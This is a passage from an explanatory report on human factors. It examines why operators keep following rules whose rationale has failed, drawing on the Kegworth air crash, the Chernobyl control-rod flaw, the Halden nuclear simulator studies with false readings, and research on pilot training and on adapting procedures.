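The first officer is a rough comparison, because he had no earlier experience of jets with unreliable gauges and still missed the reading. Neither pilot's training had stressed the gauges, and the new electronic display marked the vibration level with a small light that was harder to see than a mechanical pointer. The commander's old rule may explain why he did not look, but he might have missed the reading even without it.

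The shaking stopped within a second or two after the crew throttled back the right engine. They had disconnected the automatic throttle to do this, and the damaged left engine happened to settle at a slightly lower speed, where it ran more smoothly. The change looked to the pilots like proof that they had chosen correctly.

Suppose the commander had been 60 percent sure the right-hand engine was failing. Suppose also that the shaking would stop at that moment 90 percent of the time if he was correct and 2 percent of the time, by coincidence, if he was wrong. Once it stopped, he should have been more than 98 percent sure. These figures are invented, but they show how little reason he had to reconsider unless he looked at the gauge. Trimble thought only an exceptional crew would have questioned the connection. RVS's *British Midland B737-400 at Kegworth*, a note by a German computing research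 group, calls this the only accident known to its author in which a coincidence seemed to confirm a mistaken action in this way.

The pilots did not shut down the right engine until two minutes and seven seconds after the first vibration. Their checklist for high vibration called for reducing power and did not require a shutdown. But Trimble noted that almost every engine problem in the flight simulator ended in a shutdown, so the crew may have been following a rule they had learned in training that no one meant to teach.

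The pilots had other chances to discover the mistake. Many passengers and three of the cabin crew saw flames from the left engine, but nobody told the pilots. According to the report's findings, republished by the American aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), the commander started to review what had happened about seven and a half minutes after the vibration began. A message from air traffic control interrupted him, and he did not return to the review. By then, the heavy workload probably mattered at least as much as any belief from earlier aircraft.

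### The shutdown button at Chernobyl

Early on 26 April 1986, at the end of an electrical test, the operators of reactor 4 at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine pressed the emergency shutdown button. This sent the control rods into the core to absorb the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going, but the reactor exploded seconds later.

The design of the rods was partly the cause. In a reactor of this type, water absorbs some neutrons, while graphite slows them and helps sustain the reaction. To avoid wasting neutrons, the designers hung a length of graphite below the absorbing part of most rods, so that a withdrawn rod left graphite in the core instead of water. But the graphite was shorter than the core, and about 1.25 metres of water remained underneath it. When a fully withdrawn rod started to move down, its graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. The reaction there became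 stronger before the absorbing part had moved far enough to weaken it.

When enough control rods were already partly inserted, a shutdown still reduced power overall. That night the operators had withdrawn nearly all of the rods to keep the reactor running at low power. In this state, pressing the shutdown button at first added reactivity, which pushed the chain reaction to grow.

At Chernobyl, the rule was to press a button to shut the reactor down, and its rationale was that inserting the rods would weaken the reaction. That rationale had clearly failed, but the accident is a poor example of people clinging to an old rule. Almost any operator would have pressed the button, since nothing on the control panel showed that it would have the opposite effect. It is also uncertain whether the operators pressed it because they saw something wrong or because the test was over.

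Their designers knew about the effect. Engineers had observed it in 1983, during tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, and the design organisation told other bodies and promised changes. It had not made those changes by 1986, apparently because many people thought the dangerous conditions would never occur. As after the Davis-Besse incident, the knowledge that the rule could fail had not reached the people who had to use it.

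The operators also broke a rule without knowing its full purpose. Procedures required them to keep a minimum amount of control-rod absorption in the core, and they went below it. They understood this limit mainly as a way to control how power was distributed through the core. Nobody had explained to them that the shutdown system also depended on it.

In 1986, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, blamed the Chernobyl accident mostly on human errors and violations of operating rules. Its first report relied on what Soviet experts had told a meeting in Vienna that August. The group's 1992 report, *The Chernobyl Accident*, drew on later Soviet investigations and gave much more weight to the design of the reactor and its control rods.

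Some of the operators' supposed violations broke no rules. In its 1986 report, the group had criticised them for running the reactor below 700 megawatts, which it believed was forbidden, but no such rule existed at the time. The operators had also blocked an automatic shutdown signal from the turbines, which the procedures allowed. The group still thought that many of the crew's actions were ill-judged. It described pressing the shutdown button as possibly the decisive factor in the accident. The reactor was already unstable because its reaction also grew stronger as cooling water turned to steam.

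A reader of the 1986 Chernobyl report would have classified the accident as a case of deliberate violations. By 1992, investigators knew more about the rules and the reactor, and the accident had become a leading example of a safety rule that failed because of a hidden design fault. An accident report published within a year or two may therefore be a good record of events but an unreliable guide to why people acted as they did, especially if the organisations supplying the information have something to hide.

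### What accident files leave out

Accident investigators start with a disaster and look for the mistakes that led to it. They seldom look at flights that landed safely despite the same mistakes, so accident reports can't show how often people keep following a rule after the reason for it is gone, or how often this causes harm.

After the Northwest crash, the NTSB reviewed other incidents of suspected ice in the airspeed system, which provide a partial comparison. Many of those pilots had also misunderstood the rising airspeed, often blaming unusual weather, but all of the crews went back to flying by attitude until they could clear the ice or leave the cloud. These incidents suggest that the misunderstanding was common and usually survivable, and that the Northwest crew died because they kept acting on the airspeed reading. Without them, the misunderstanding would have looked like the decisive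 error.

After the Air France accident, the BEA similarly studied more than a dozen other losses of airspeed data on the same family of aircraft. None had ended in a crash, although many of those crews had not used the written procedure either.

Knowing the outcome also affects how people judge a decision. If the broken blade at Kegworth had been in the right engine, the crew would have responded to the same vibration just as hurriedly, but hardly anyone would have criticised them. Trimble wrote that throttling back the right engine would have been entirely appropriate if the instruments had given no clear indication, provided that the commander then tried the left. The same bias favours crews who depart from a checklist and save the aircraft.

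Reports of less serious incidents can fill part of the gap. In the United States, NASA runs a voluntary system for pilots and others to report safety problems. Burian and Barshi (2003), in *Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, searched it for terms such as "emergency" and found just over 250 pilots' reports from January 1999 to July 2000, of which they judged 107 relevant.

They called an emergency "textbook" if it generally involved a single malfunction, crews had practised it thoroughly in a simulator, and a good checklist existed for it. Burian and colleagues later published the counts.

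| Type of emergency | Handled well | Not handled well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 19 (86%) | 3 | 22 |
| Non-textbook | 6 (7%) | 79 | 85 |
| Total | 25 (23%) | 82 | 107 |

The counts add up, although the 2003 paper could be misread as saying that all 85 non-textbook emergencies went badly. The difference between 86 and 7 percent is what we would expect if practised rules work well in the cases they were made for and badly elsewhere.

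But part of the difference comes from how the categories were defined. An emergency counted as textbook only if it had a good checklist, and "not handled well" included problems with the checklists and other materials. A bad checklist could therefore put an event in both the non-textbook row and the "not handled well" column, even if the pilots did everything right. Mistakes by other people, such as air traffic controllers, also counted toward "not handled well".

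The reports are also unverified, and they are not a random sample. Burian and colleagues warn that pilots usually file them when things have gone badly, so the 7 percent does not mean that crews mishandle 93 percent of unfamiliar emergencies. *The Effect of Interruptions on Flight Crew Performance*, which used the same reporting system, adds that people are more likely to report an incident when they need the immunity from penalties that a report can bring.

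The researchers did not count how often a crew followed a rule after its rationale had failed. A non-textbook emergency might go badly because the crew applied a familiar rule where it did not fit, but also because they had too much to do, faced several failures at once or had no rule to follow.

A few of the individual reports do describe rules applied in conditions they weren't written for. One crew lost hydraulic pressure while taxiing and used a checklist designed for the same failure in flight. The aircraft ran off the end of the taxiway. Another pilot pointed out that the Boeing 757 smoke checklist required crews to switch off a fan that was harmless to lose in the air but was the main source of equipment cooling when the aircraft was on the ground. Both rules were written down, apparently with only flight in mind.

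One pilot complained that false alarms from cargo smoke detectors would eventually lead some crews to ignore them. Burian and colleagues cite a finding of 200 false cargo smoke alarms for every real one between 1994 and 1999. A crew that ignored every alarm would nearly always have been right, much as pilots had once been right to ignore vibration gauges. But missing a real fire is so dangerous that investigating each alarm can still make sense.

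One pilot whose landing gear would not extend went through the procedure six times in a row. Burian and Barshi found that many pilots seemed to have no guidance on how many times to repeat a procedure. Whether six attempts were too many depends on how often another attempt works after earlier ones have failed, and voluntary reports do not show how often that happens.

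## Simulator studies with hidden or false readings

In a simulator, unlike in a real accident, researchers can compare how different crews handle the same emergency and can choose which instruments fail. Researchers at the Halden Reactor Project, a research centre in Norway, did this in autumn 2006 with 14 crews of licensed operators from one nuclear plant. Each crew faced two emergencies, and each emergency had a plain version and a complicated one with false or missing readings.

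The runs provided data for a test of human reliability analysis (HRA), the part of a plant's risk calculations that estimates how likely operators are to fail at a task. *International HRA Empirical Study* (Bye, Lois and colleagues, 2011) reported on the first emergency, a broken tube in a steam generator. A later volume (Dang, Forester and colleagues, 2014) covered the second, a loss of feedwater. The NRC's final report, *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), gives the overall findings.

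The crews used *symptom-based procedures*, in which operators choose actions based on measured plant conditions rather than a diagnosis of the event. This lets operators respond correctly without knowing what has gone wrong, as long as the measurements are accurate.

### A tube rupture without radiation

The reactor's water passes through each steam generator in thin tubes. If a tube breaks, radioactive water leaks into the steam side and may escape outdoors. The crew has to work out which of the three generators is leaking, close its steam outlets and stop its water supply.

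In the plain version, radiation alarms on the steam side went off almost at once. After a reactor shutdown, operators follow a general emergency procedure, and at step 19 they check the steam side for radiation. If they find any, they switch to a separate procedure for tube ruptures.

In the complicated version, a large steam pipe broke just before the tube did. Valves on the steam lines closed automatically, and the experimenters disabled the remaining radiation readings. Operators who reached step 19 saw no sign of radiation, so they followed the instructions and stayed in the general procedure.

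Later steps could also have revealed the rupture, but crews could easily complete them without noticing it. At step 21, operators consider stopping the emergency pumps if the reactor's pressure is stable or rising. The pressure was falling, but several crews put this down to the cooling under way and wrongly switched to the procedure for stopping the pumps. At step 24, operators try to keep the water level in each generator between 10 and 50 percent. A level they can't control points to a broken tube, but a leaking generator could still be within that range when they checked it. Only two crews switched to the tube rupture procedure at about this point, and they relied on their own knowledge rather than the step.

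Most crews found the leak by noticing that the level in one generator was rising and working out why. Isolating that generator took about 16 minutes on average in the plain version and 27 in the complicated one, and all 14 crews were slower in the complicated version. One crew missed the organisers' 20-minute deadline for the plain version, and seven missed the 25-minute deadline for the complicated one, the slowest taking 45 minutes. Another crew ran over in the plain version, but Bye and colleagues did not count this as a failure because the crew had correctly begun with a new procedure for small leaks. Thirteen crews would have missed a 20-minute deadline in the complicated version. The missing radiation readings may not account for the whole delay, because the crews also had to deal with a broken steam pipe.

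A crew's speed in the plain version, an ordinary tube rupture, poorly predicted its speed in the complicated one. The two slowest crews in the plain version both met the later deadline, while the crew that took 45 minutes in the complicated version had needed only 14 in the plain one.

### Water levels that never reached the trigger

In the second emergency, the steam generators lost their water supply and began to boil dry, which would leave the reactor with no normal way to remove its heat. The last resort is *bleed and feed*, in which operators open relief valves to release hot coolant from the reactor system while pumps push cold water in.

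Operators try to restore the water supply first. They start bleed and feed when the reactor's pressure gets too high, or when the level in two of the three generators falls below 12 percent. They wait because above 12 percent they still have time to try something less drastic.

In the complicated version, the level readings for two of the generators were false and never dropped below 12 percent, so they would not satisfy the condition even when all three generators were empty. To start in time, operators had to notice that two readings had stopped falling although no water was coming in, and conclude that those readings were wrong.

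The procedure also required them to lower the pressure in the generators so that a different set of pumps could supply water. The experimenters had arranged the scenario so that this would not work, and lowering the pressure also made the generators empty sooner.

Because of simulator problems, only ten runs were usable. All ten crews started bleed and feed before the generators were empty in the plain version, but only three did in the complicated version.

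| What happened in the complicated version | Crews | When they started bleed and feed |
|---|---|---|
| Worked out that the levels were false | 1 | With 3% of the water left |
| Reacted to high reactor pressure instead | 2 | With 18% and 12% left |
| Suspected the levels but kept trying to restore the supply | 2 | 4 and 7 minutes after the generators emptied |
| Did not notice, and looked only at current values | 3 | 6, 9 and 17 minutes after |
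| Did not notice, with graphs of the levels on display | 2 | 15 and 24 minutes after |

Of the three crews counted as successful, two reacted to high pressure that they had caused themselves, one by starting emergency injection when it wasn't needed and the other by failing to lower the pressure in the generators. NRC describes their success as spurious. The third was the only one of the ten crews to recognize the false readings and act in time, but a former shift supervisor who rated the runs gave it the lowest possible score because it had waited too long after spotting the problem.

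In that crew, the reactor operator had to persuade the shift supervisor that the real levels were below 12 percent. In another crew, the operators suspected the readings but their supervisor disagreed, and they started seven minutes late. Noticing a false reading helps little if the person who noticed it can't convince the decision-maker.

All seven late crews did start within 25 minutes of the generators emptying, the organisers' estimate of the time available before core damage, though one had only a minute left. By then, the false readings had become flat lines at different levels, which looked much more like broken instruments. The crews that had got water from the other pumps had also lost it, so they no longer had a competing task. Either change could explain why the crews finally acted, but both suggest that they had not become fixated on the rule.

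### The same leak with two displays

The complicated tube rupture also included a faulty relief valve on the pressurizer, the same kind of valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island. Crews could open it to lower the reactor's pressure, but when they tried to close it, it stayed slightly open and kept leaking coolant. The display showed the valve as open for half the crews and as closed for the other half. Each crew had five minutes to shut the block valve behind it.

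| Display showed | Shut the block valve within five minutes | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 7 of 7 | 13 seconds to 2 minutes 58 seconds |
| Closed | 0 of 7 | 6, 18, 23 and 33 minutes; three crews never did |

This is close to a controlled experiment, because the fault was the same and only the display differed. If the display had made no difference and the crews had been assigned at random, a split this clean in the expected direction would have occurred once in 3,432 times. The crews with the false display were also not weaker, since only two of them had missed the deadline for isolating the leaking generator, compared with five of the crews that saw the true display.

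Step 18 of the procedure checks for this fault by having operators look at whether the reactor's pressure is rising. With the valve properly shut, the emergency pumps should have raised the pressure quickly. But the leak was small enough for the pumps to make up most of the loss, so the pressure usually held steady or rose slightly. The crews attributed this to cooling and went on to stop the pumps, after which the pressure fell and the leak became easier to see. Two crews missed step 18. Several had opened the relief valve while still on step 16, which leads straight to step 19.

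The leak kept raising the level and temperature in the tank that collects coolant from the relief valve, so operators could have detected it there. However, the tank's alarm always sounds when operators use the valve, and it had since cleared, so they would have had to check the tank without an alarm to prompt them. A note in step 9 reminded them to check the tank for signs of a faulty valve, but few did so in time.

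Both groups of crews trusted the display, and those that saw the correct reading, "open", were no more careful than the others. Five of them shut the block valve within 30 seconds and without discussion, although the leak was too small for the pressure to confirm the reading. They would presumably have done the same if the display had been wrong. Trusting a false "open" would have done little harm, since shutting a block valve is easy, but trusting a false "closed" left the reactor losing coolant.

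For the first five minutes, the crews with the false display had hardly any reason to change course, and Bye and colleagues agree that nothing obvious would have led them to investigate. Their later behavior is better evidence of persistence. Three of the crews took another 13 to 28 minutes to shut the valve, although the signs of a leak had become clearer.

Two of the three crews that never shut it still recognised fairly early that coolant was escaping, and turned to the procedure for a tube rupture combined with another leak. The third crew never understood that it had a problem with the valve and was still following the ordinary tube rupture procedure late in the run.

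### Following the wording or the purpose

At step 19, some operators saw that the water level in one steam generator was rising above the levels in the other two. The step was meant to find a ruptured generator, but its wording referred only to radiation. The operators found no radiation and carried on without considering what the rising level meant.

After the relief valve had stuck, one crew concluded about 15 minutes into the leak that the reactor was losing coolant. Its supervisor decided to change procedures only after about half an hour, and even then wanted to meet a written condition for the change exactly. One such condition was that the coolant had come too close to boiling. The crew could see this coming but let it happen before changing procedures.

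Schauer's worry about people misjudging exceptions does not apply here, because the supervisor had already judged correctly. Waiting only let the plant's condition get worse. Bye and colleagues suggest that some crews coped with stress by following the text literally, which minimized the thinking they had to do.

Departing from the procedure had mixed results. Most crews found the broken tube by their own reasoning after the radiation check failed to reveal it. But one operator, without telling his colleagues, tried to fine-tune the reactor's pressure in a way the procedure did not allow. Meanwhile, the pressure in the leaking generator dropped, nobody noticed, and he missed the target.

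The procedure sometimes conflicted with ordinary good practice. Operators normally release steam carefully when cooling the reactor quickly, because releasing too much can trigger automatic protection systems. In the plain tube rupture, the procedure called for releasing it at the maximum rate, without warning of this risk. Four of the 14 crews would have done better to use their usual caution, because they set off a system that closed the steam lines, and three of them lost time working out what had happened.

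In the complicated version, the steam lines were already closed, so crews could not cool the reactor this way. Two crews forgot about the closed lines and tried it anyway. They took 9 and 12 minutes to cool the reactor, while most crews took 5 to 7. But with only one method left, the crews as a whole were faster at this task than in the plain version. The worst failures came where a false or missing reading hid the cue.

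In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) studied American crews who used the same type of procedures in training simulators for the same type of plant. Bye and colleagues compared the problems found in that study with their own list and found them similar. The trouble with following procedures literally is therefore unlikely to be limited to Halden or to one plant's training.

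Differences in experience did not obviously explain why some crews did better than others. The operators who reported their time at the plant had worked there for 21 years on average. The crews had practised tube ruptures in a simulator twice a year, but bleed and feed only once every six years. Lack of practice alone can't explain why seven of the ten crews were late in the complicated loss of feedwater, since all of them handled the plain one in time.

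### From Halden to other control rooms

The failure rates probably do not apply directly to a working plant. Each crew had three people, while such an emergency would normally also involve a turbine operator, field operators and often an extra operator or supervisor. Bye and colleagues think the missing turbine operator made no significant difference in the tube rupture. In the loss of feedwater, NRC found that the assistant operator, who usually watches the water levels, had to take on the turbine operator's work. A fourth person might well have noticed that two of the levels had stopped falling.

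The crews also worked with computer screens instead of the panels they used at their home plants, after about eight hours of preparation. The researchers saw few problems with the screens, but operators might spot an odd reading sooner on a panel they have looked at for years.

The deadlines for the tube rupture came partly from trainers' expectations, so a crew that missed one was slow but had not necessarily endangered the core. The deadline for bleed and feed had a firmer physical basis, since it was the moment the generators ran dry. The further 25 minutes was only an average estimate, and the simulator could not accurately model core damage.

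The results are probably better than they would be in practice, because operators who have travelled to a research centre for an experiment expect something to go wrong and may be quicker to doubt an instrument than they would be on an ordinary night shift. The experimenters also chose failures that would defeat particular steps, so the runs can't show how often real instruments fail in this way.

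The NRC later supported a second project, the U.S. HRA Empirical Study, to address the limitations of the first. Like the first, it compared analysts' predictions with the performance of real crews. One of its emergencies combined the two from Halden, with a total loss of feedwater followed by a tube rupture.

Thirteen teams of analysts at Halden predicted how the crews would do without knowing the results. Many teams underestimated the chance of failure for the two hardest tube rupture tasks, which were isolating the leaking generator without radiation readings and shutting the block valve when the display showed "closed". The chess experts made the same kind of error when they overestimated how many players would find the shorter mate, but the analysts made it despite having a detailed description of the false readings.

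NRC attributes some of this optimism to an assumption that good emergency procedures will lead most crews to act in much the same way. The guidance for one method allowed analysts to assume that operators need no further diagnosis once they have entered the symptom-based procedures. But in the loss of feedwater, crews could be in the right procedure, reading the right condition, and still have to work out that two of their three level readings were false.

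## Changes to procedures and training, and how they were tested

The Halden crews worked from procedures that the nuclear industry had rewritten because of Three Mile Island. Aviation's remedies include less predictable training and a way to fly without an airspeed reading. Researchers have compared some of the new training with the old, but the case for the new nuclear procedures rests mainly on reasoning about how accidents unfold.

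### From diagnosis to symptoms

Before 1979, nuclear plants generally had one emergency procedure for each accident their designers had analysed. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), operators first had to identify which of these accidents had occurred. They could choose the wrong one, or face an accident that had no procedure. Lochbaum (2016), in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*, adds that even a correct diagnosis did not help much if the equipment named in the procedure was broken.

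With symptom-based procedures, operators watch a few essential functions, such as cooling the core, and respond to whichever is at risk. The decision to cut back the emergency pumps at Three Mile Island, which ruined the reactor, shows the difference.

A crew using the old procedures first tries to work out what has happened. Falling pressure suggests a leak, but the rising water level in the pressurizer seems to rule one out, so the crew applies the ordinary limit on that level and turns the pumps down.

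A crew using the new form checks how close the water is to boiling by comparing its temperature with the boiling point at the current pressure. The difference is called the *subcooling margin*. At Three Mile Island, the margin was almost 50°F in normal operation and had dropped to zero by the time the pressure fell to 1,540 psi. A rule against cutting the pumps while the margin is small would have kept them running, as would the rule Bert Dunn proposed after Davis-Besse.

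The new form of the rule still depends on accurate instruments. If the pressure gauge had stuck at its normal 2,155 psi, the crew would have calculated a margin of almost 50°F while the water boiled. They might have stopped the pumps more confidently than the real crew did, because they would have been following a rule written for emergencies. Comparing several gauges gives some protection, but at Halden two of the three water level readings were false.

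Symptom-based procedures therefore help most with events the old list did not cover. They help much less when a cue is false, and may even make the error harder to catch if operators stop asking what has happened. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) use "irony" to mean a solution that makes a problem worse, and apply the term to the human factors field's reliance on training and procedures.

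There is little direct evidence that the change reduced errors. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, which reviewed the industry's efforts after the accident, concluded that the new approaches had "in theory" the potential to produce effective guidelines. It also raised the concern that different accidents can produce the same symptoms, so operators may misread the situation and respond badly. The NRC planned its own calculations to check the methods that reactor manufacturers used in writing the procedures. One reason was that it expected this work to reduce operator errors.

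A fair test would have similar crews handle the same emergencies, some with the old procedures and some with the new. All the Halden crews used the new procedures, so their results show where those procedures fail but not whether they are better than the old ones. Accident records can't show this either, because plants also changed their training and instruments after 1979. The argument is convincing for an accident like Three Mile Island, but how much the change helps across all emergencies is unknown.

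### Flying without an airspeed reading

Pilots have a procedure specifically for a false cue. At a given weight and altitude, an aircraft settles at a predictable speed for a given nose angle and engine power. By setting these, a pilot can keep to a safe speed without measuring it.

The crew first disconnects the systems that may be acting on the bad data, usually the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the guidance bars on the display. The pilot then sets the nose angle and engine power from memory. At the time of the Air France accident, the settings for an Airbus A330 above 10,000 feet were 5 degrees nose-up and normal climb power. The pilot in that accident raised the nose much further. Once the aircraft is steady, the crew looks up more exact settings in a table and tries to find out whether any airspeed indicator still works.

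Pilots have no reason to start the procedure for unreliable airspeed until they notice that the reading is wrong. The procedure also requires flying by hand, which airline pilots may rarely do at high altitude. *Test pilot and airline pilot differences in facing unexpected events* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared the two groups in situations that included unreliable airspeed, and recommended that airline pilots practise manual flying more.

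It is hard to say how many accidents the procedure has prevented. French investigators reviewed similar failures after the Air France accident and found that none had ended in a crash, so most may be survivable without the procedure if the pilot does not make a large change.

### Practising the unexpected

Airlines have traditionally tested pilots on emergencies the pilots know are coming. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Steve Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested whether pilots can still use those skills when the emergency looks different. They put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots through emergencies in a simulator, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society.

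All 18 pilots responded correctly when the emergencies matched those in training, but pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies appeared in unfamiliar ways. The same people flew both versions, so a difference in ability between groups can't explain the result. The pilots knew the right responses, but Geven thought they lacked practice at recognising when to use them.

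The unfamiliar versions were also more surprising, so the experiment does not separate a failure to recognise the emergency from the effects of shock. It also did not test a remedy. Casner recommended that trainers vary the drills and sometimes surprise pilots, and a Dutch team tested that idea in a simulator at Delft University of Technology in 2018.

The team taught 20 airline pilots to handle a light twin-propeller aircraft when one engine loses power. The stronger engine then turns and rolls the aircraft towards the weaker one. A pilot can counter this with the controls, but below about 80 knots the controls are too weak, and adding power, the usual response to flying too slowly, makes the roll worse.

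Each pilot flew 14 practice runs, about half an hour in all. Ten pilots repeated one type of failure before moving to the next, and the instructors told them in advance what would fail and what to do. The other ten practised the failures in mixed order, with changes in the wind, the timing and the engine affected. Before the first run of each pair, they knew only that something would go wrong.

In the main test, all the pilots took off from a new airport. The right engine gradually lost most of its power, and later the rudder lost 80 percent of its effect. The pilots had practised each failure separately but had never had to land with both. In another test, the airspeed indicator began to read too low after take-off, a problem nobody had practised.

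| Result | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Lost control in the air | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average power on the good engine on slowing to 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Average time to identify the false airspeed | 118 seconds | 136 seconds |

Three of the pilots with predictable practice added power as they lost control of the roll. This looks very much like a strong-but-wrong rule, although the team did not ask the pilots what they were thinking. The pilots with varied practice used less power and found the failures easier to understand.

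During practice, the pilots in the varied group took longer to identify some of the failures, probably because they had to work out what was wrong for themselves. An instructor who saw only the practice runs might therefore have preferred the predictable method. Performance during training can be a poor measure of how well the training works.

Nine against two is a big difference, even with groups this small. If the type of practice had no effect, a random split of the same 20 pilots would favour varied practice this strongly about once in 365 times. The split was not completely random, because the team moved three pilots to balance experience. The main test also came shortly after practice, so it does not show whether the benefit lasts until the next training session.

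The test with the false airspeed reading is the most relevant to masked indications. Varied practice with engines and rudders gave no clear advantage in spotting the false reading. The 18-second difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, but with nine usable results in each group, the test could also have missed a moderate benefit. Both groups took about two minutes on average, which is a long time to wait before starting a procedure for unreliable airspeed. The evidence so far supports varied training for new combinations of familiar problems, but supports it for false cues only if trainers include such cues in the practice.

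Later studies have not always found such large effects. In a study for the American aviation regulator, TNO (2022), a Dutch research organisation, compared two forms of stall training. Pilots in one group tended to be better at distinguishing a stall from other events, while those in the other pushed the nose down harder. The study found no other differences in how well the two groups flew.

Other researchers have tried to help pilots deal with shock before they decide what to do. *Startle Effect Management* (Field, Boland and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple technique for the first moments after a surprise, which the researchers developed with the airline KLM. Getting pilots to use such techniques can be difficult. In a separate trial published in 2019, researchers taught 38 airline pilots to look slowly from the side window across the instruments to the other pilot. Only seven did so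 in the training scenario that followed, and many thought it was hard to apply.

Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues (2025) noted in *Recovery from startle and surprise* that researchers had tested these methods only in simulators, and they surveyed airline pilots who used one in their work. A survey can show whether pilots find a method useful, but not whether they would have done worse without it. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (2026) reported that pilots with stronger startle responses reacted more slowly to a listening task during simulated emergencies. That supports giving pilots a moment to recover, but it does not show that they will choose a better rule afterwards.

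### Follow the procedure or adapt it?

Even a well-trained pilot sometimes has to decide whether a procedure still fits the situation. Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, contrasts two views of procedures. In the first, procedures are the safest known way to do a job, and safety comes from following them. In the second, which Dekker favours, they are resources that people have to interpret, and safety comes from skill in judging when and how to adapt them.

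He argues that operators face a double bind. People may blame them for being inflexible if they keep following a procedure that no longer fits, or for breaking the rules if they depart from it and things go wrong. Threatening to punish departures makes operators more likely to keep following a procedure that no longer fits, because they will wait for more evidence before adapting, and in an emergency they may not have time.

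Dekker's main example is Swissair Flight 111, which left New York for Geneva on 2 September 1998. In his account, the first officer wanted to descend fast and dump fuel early, but the captain told him not to descend too quickly and insisted on working through the smoke checklists. A fire was spreading above the cockpit ceiling, and the aircraft crashed into the sea near Halifax, killing all 229 people on board.

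According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation report A98H0003*, the pilots smelled something odd and attributed it to the air conditioning. About five minutes later they decided to divert to Halifax, and after ten minutes they agreed to turn away and dump fuel to lighten the aircraft for landing. The autopilot disconnected after thirteen and a half minutes, and the aircraft hit the water less than 21 minutes after the first smell. The smoke checklist alone could take 20 to 30 minutes, according to findings republished by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, so it was unsuitable for a fast-moving fire.

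It is much less clear that following it killed anyone. The Globe and Mail (2000) reported simulations in which the pilots might have landed if they had understood the danger and descended immediately. The board's later calculation, quoted in the forum thread *TSB Report on Swiss Air 111*, makes this unlikely. With an ideal emergency descent, the aircraft would have reached the runway at 01:26:17 at the earliest, 36 seconds after the flight recorders stopped in the real accident. Its systems would have been failing one after another on the final approach. The board concluded that the pilots could not have landed safely from any point after the first smell.

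The conclusion is somewhat uncertain because the aircraft kept flying for more than five minutes after the recorders stopped, and nobody knows how well the pilots could still see or control it. The calculation is also theoretical, and the gap is only 36 seconds. But there is no good evidence that a bolder captain would have saved the flight.

The captain may not have been following rules by rote. He was an instructor who taught the smoke checklist in the simulator, and he made his students explain the consequences of each step before they carried it out. The area where the fire was spreading also had no smoke or fire detector. The crew may have understood their procedures well but not known that the fire was spreading, which would have made them hurry.

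US Airways Flight 1549 is the usual example of successful adaptation. On 15 January 2009, birds struck the Airbus A320 soon after take-off from LaGuardia Airport in New York, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. According to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, the aircraft reached only about 3,060 feet. The captain turned on the engine ignition and started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, before asking the first officer to find the checklist for a double engine failure.

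The checklist had three parts, and the first officer started on part one while the captain flew. Both realised that they were too low to reach the best speed for restarting the engines by diving. The captain landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived (NTSB, 2010).

The NTSB found that starting the auxiliary power unit improved the outcome because it maintained electrical power and the computer's stall protection. It also concluded that landing on the river gave the best chance of survival. The crew still used the checklist, dividing the work so that one pilot could follow it while the other dealt with what it did not cover.

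In the best-known recent case of adaptation in aviation, the checklist failed because it wasn't written for an emergency at low altitude. The NTSB thought the crew would have been more likely to finish one that was, and recommended that manufacturers write such a checklist and that airlines adopt it. Luck also helped, since the aircraft happened to carry equipment for long flights over water and rescuers were close by.

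### Why most departures may be mistakes

Defenders of strict compliance can reply that pilots who depart from procedures seldom do as well as the captain of Flight 1549. A 1987 study by Lautman and Gallimore, which Dekker cites, identified departures from basic procedures as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. A speaker quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation said that in about 30 percent of fatal accidents each year, some of the criteria for abandoning a landing are met, though he cautioned that the crews did not necessarily know this.

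Dekker objects that these figures lack a comparison, because people also depart from procedures on flights that end safely, perhaps just as often. This is a good objection, but it also applies to his own examples. He cites Swissair and the 1949 Mann Gulch fire, in which the firefighters who died were those who kept carrying their tools, as their organisation required. He chose both cases because they ended badly, so they don't show how often following a procedure saves people.

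When a procedure fits almost every emergency, even pilots with good judgement can be wrong most of the times they depart from it. Suppose it fits 980 of 1,000 emergencies. Pilots correctly depart from it in 18 of the other 20, but also mistakenly depart from it in 49 (5 percent) of the 980 it fits. Of their 67 departures, almost three-quarters are mistakes.

Giving them this freedom could still be right. With these invented figures, it reduces overall harm if failing to adapt when they need to is more than about 2.7 times (49 / 18) as harmful as departing from the rules unnecessarily. The ratio might be far higher in a fire or a double engine failure, but in a routine landing, departing from the rules may itself be the main danger.

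Better training could improve both numbers. Dekker recommends developing people's skill at adapting instead of simply giving them more freedom. He describes, for example, deciding in advance which tasks pilots should drop first when overloaded. He acknowledged in 2003 that nobody really knew how to teach people to adapt. The Dutch experiment is a partial answer, at least for pilots who already understand the principle behind a problem.

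### When the equipment has changed

None of these remedies alerts operators when new equipment has made a rule obsolete. A symptom-based procedure can contain an outdated threshold, and operators who train on an outdated simulator will learn how the old plant behaved, however varied the scenarios. A statement of purpose, like those added to some procedures at Three Mile Island, lets readers check whether a procedure still suits the new equipment, but it doesn't ensure that they will.

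Dekker's advice to study the gap between written procedures and actual work comes closest to dealing with rules whose rationale has failed. He describes aircraft mechanics who develop their own methods because they lack the time, tools or parts to follow the official ones. Their supervisors take safe results as proof that everyone is following the manual. Such a gap may mean that the manual is out of date.

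However, it may be the workers' practice that is out of date. A manager studying British Midland's pilots before the Kegworth crash might have found that some ignored the engine vibration gauges, but only someone who knew the gauges had improved could have recognized that the habit was out of date.

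## Incident reports on automated systems

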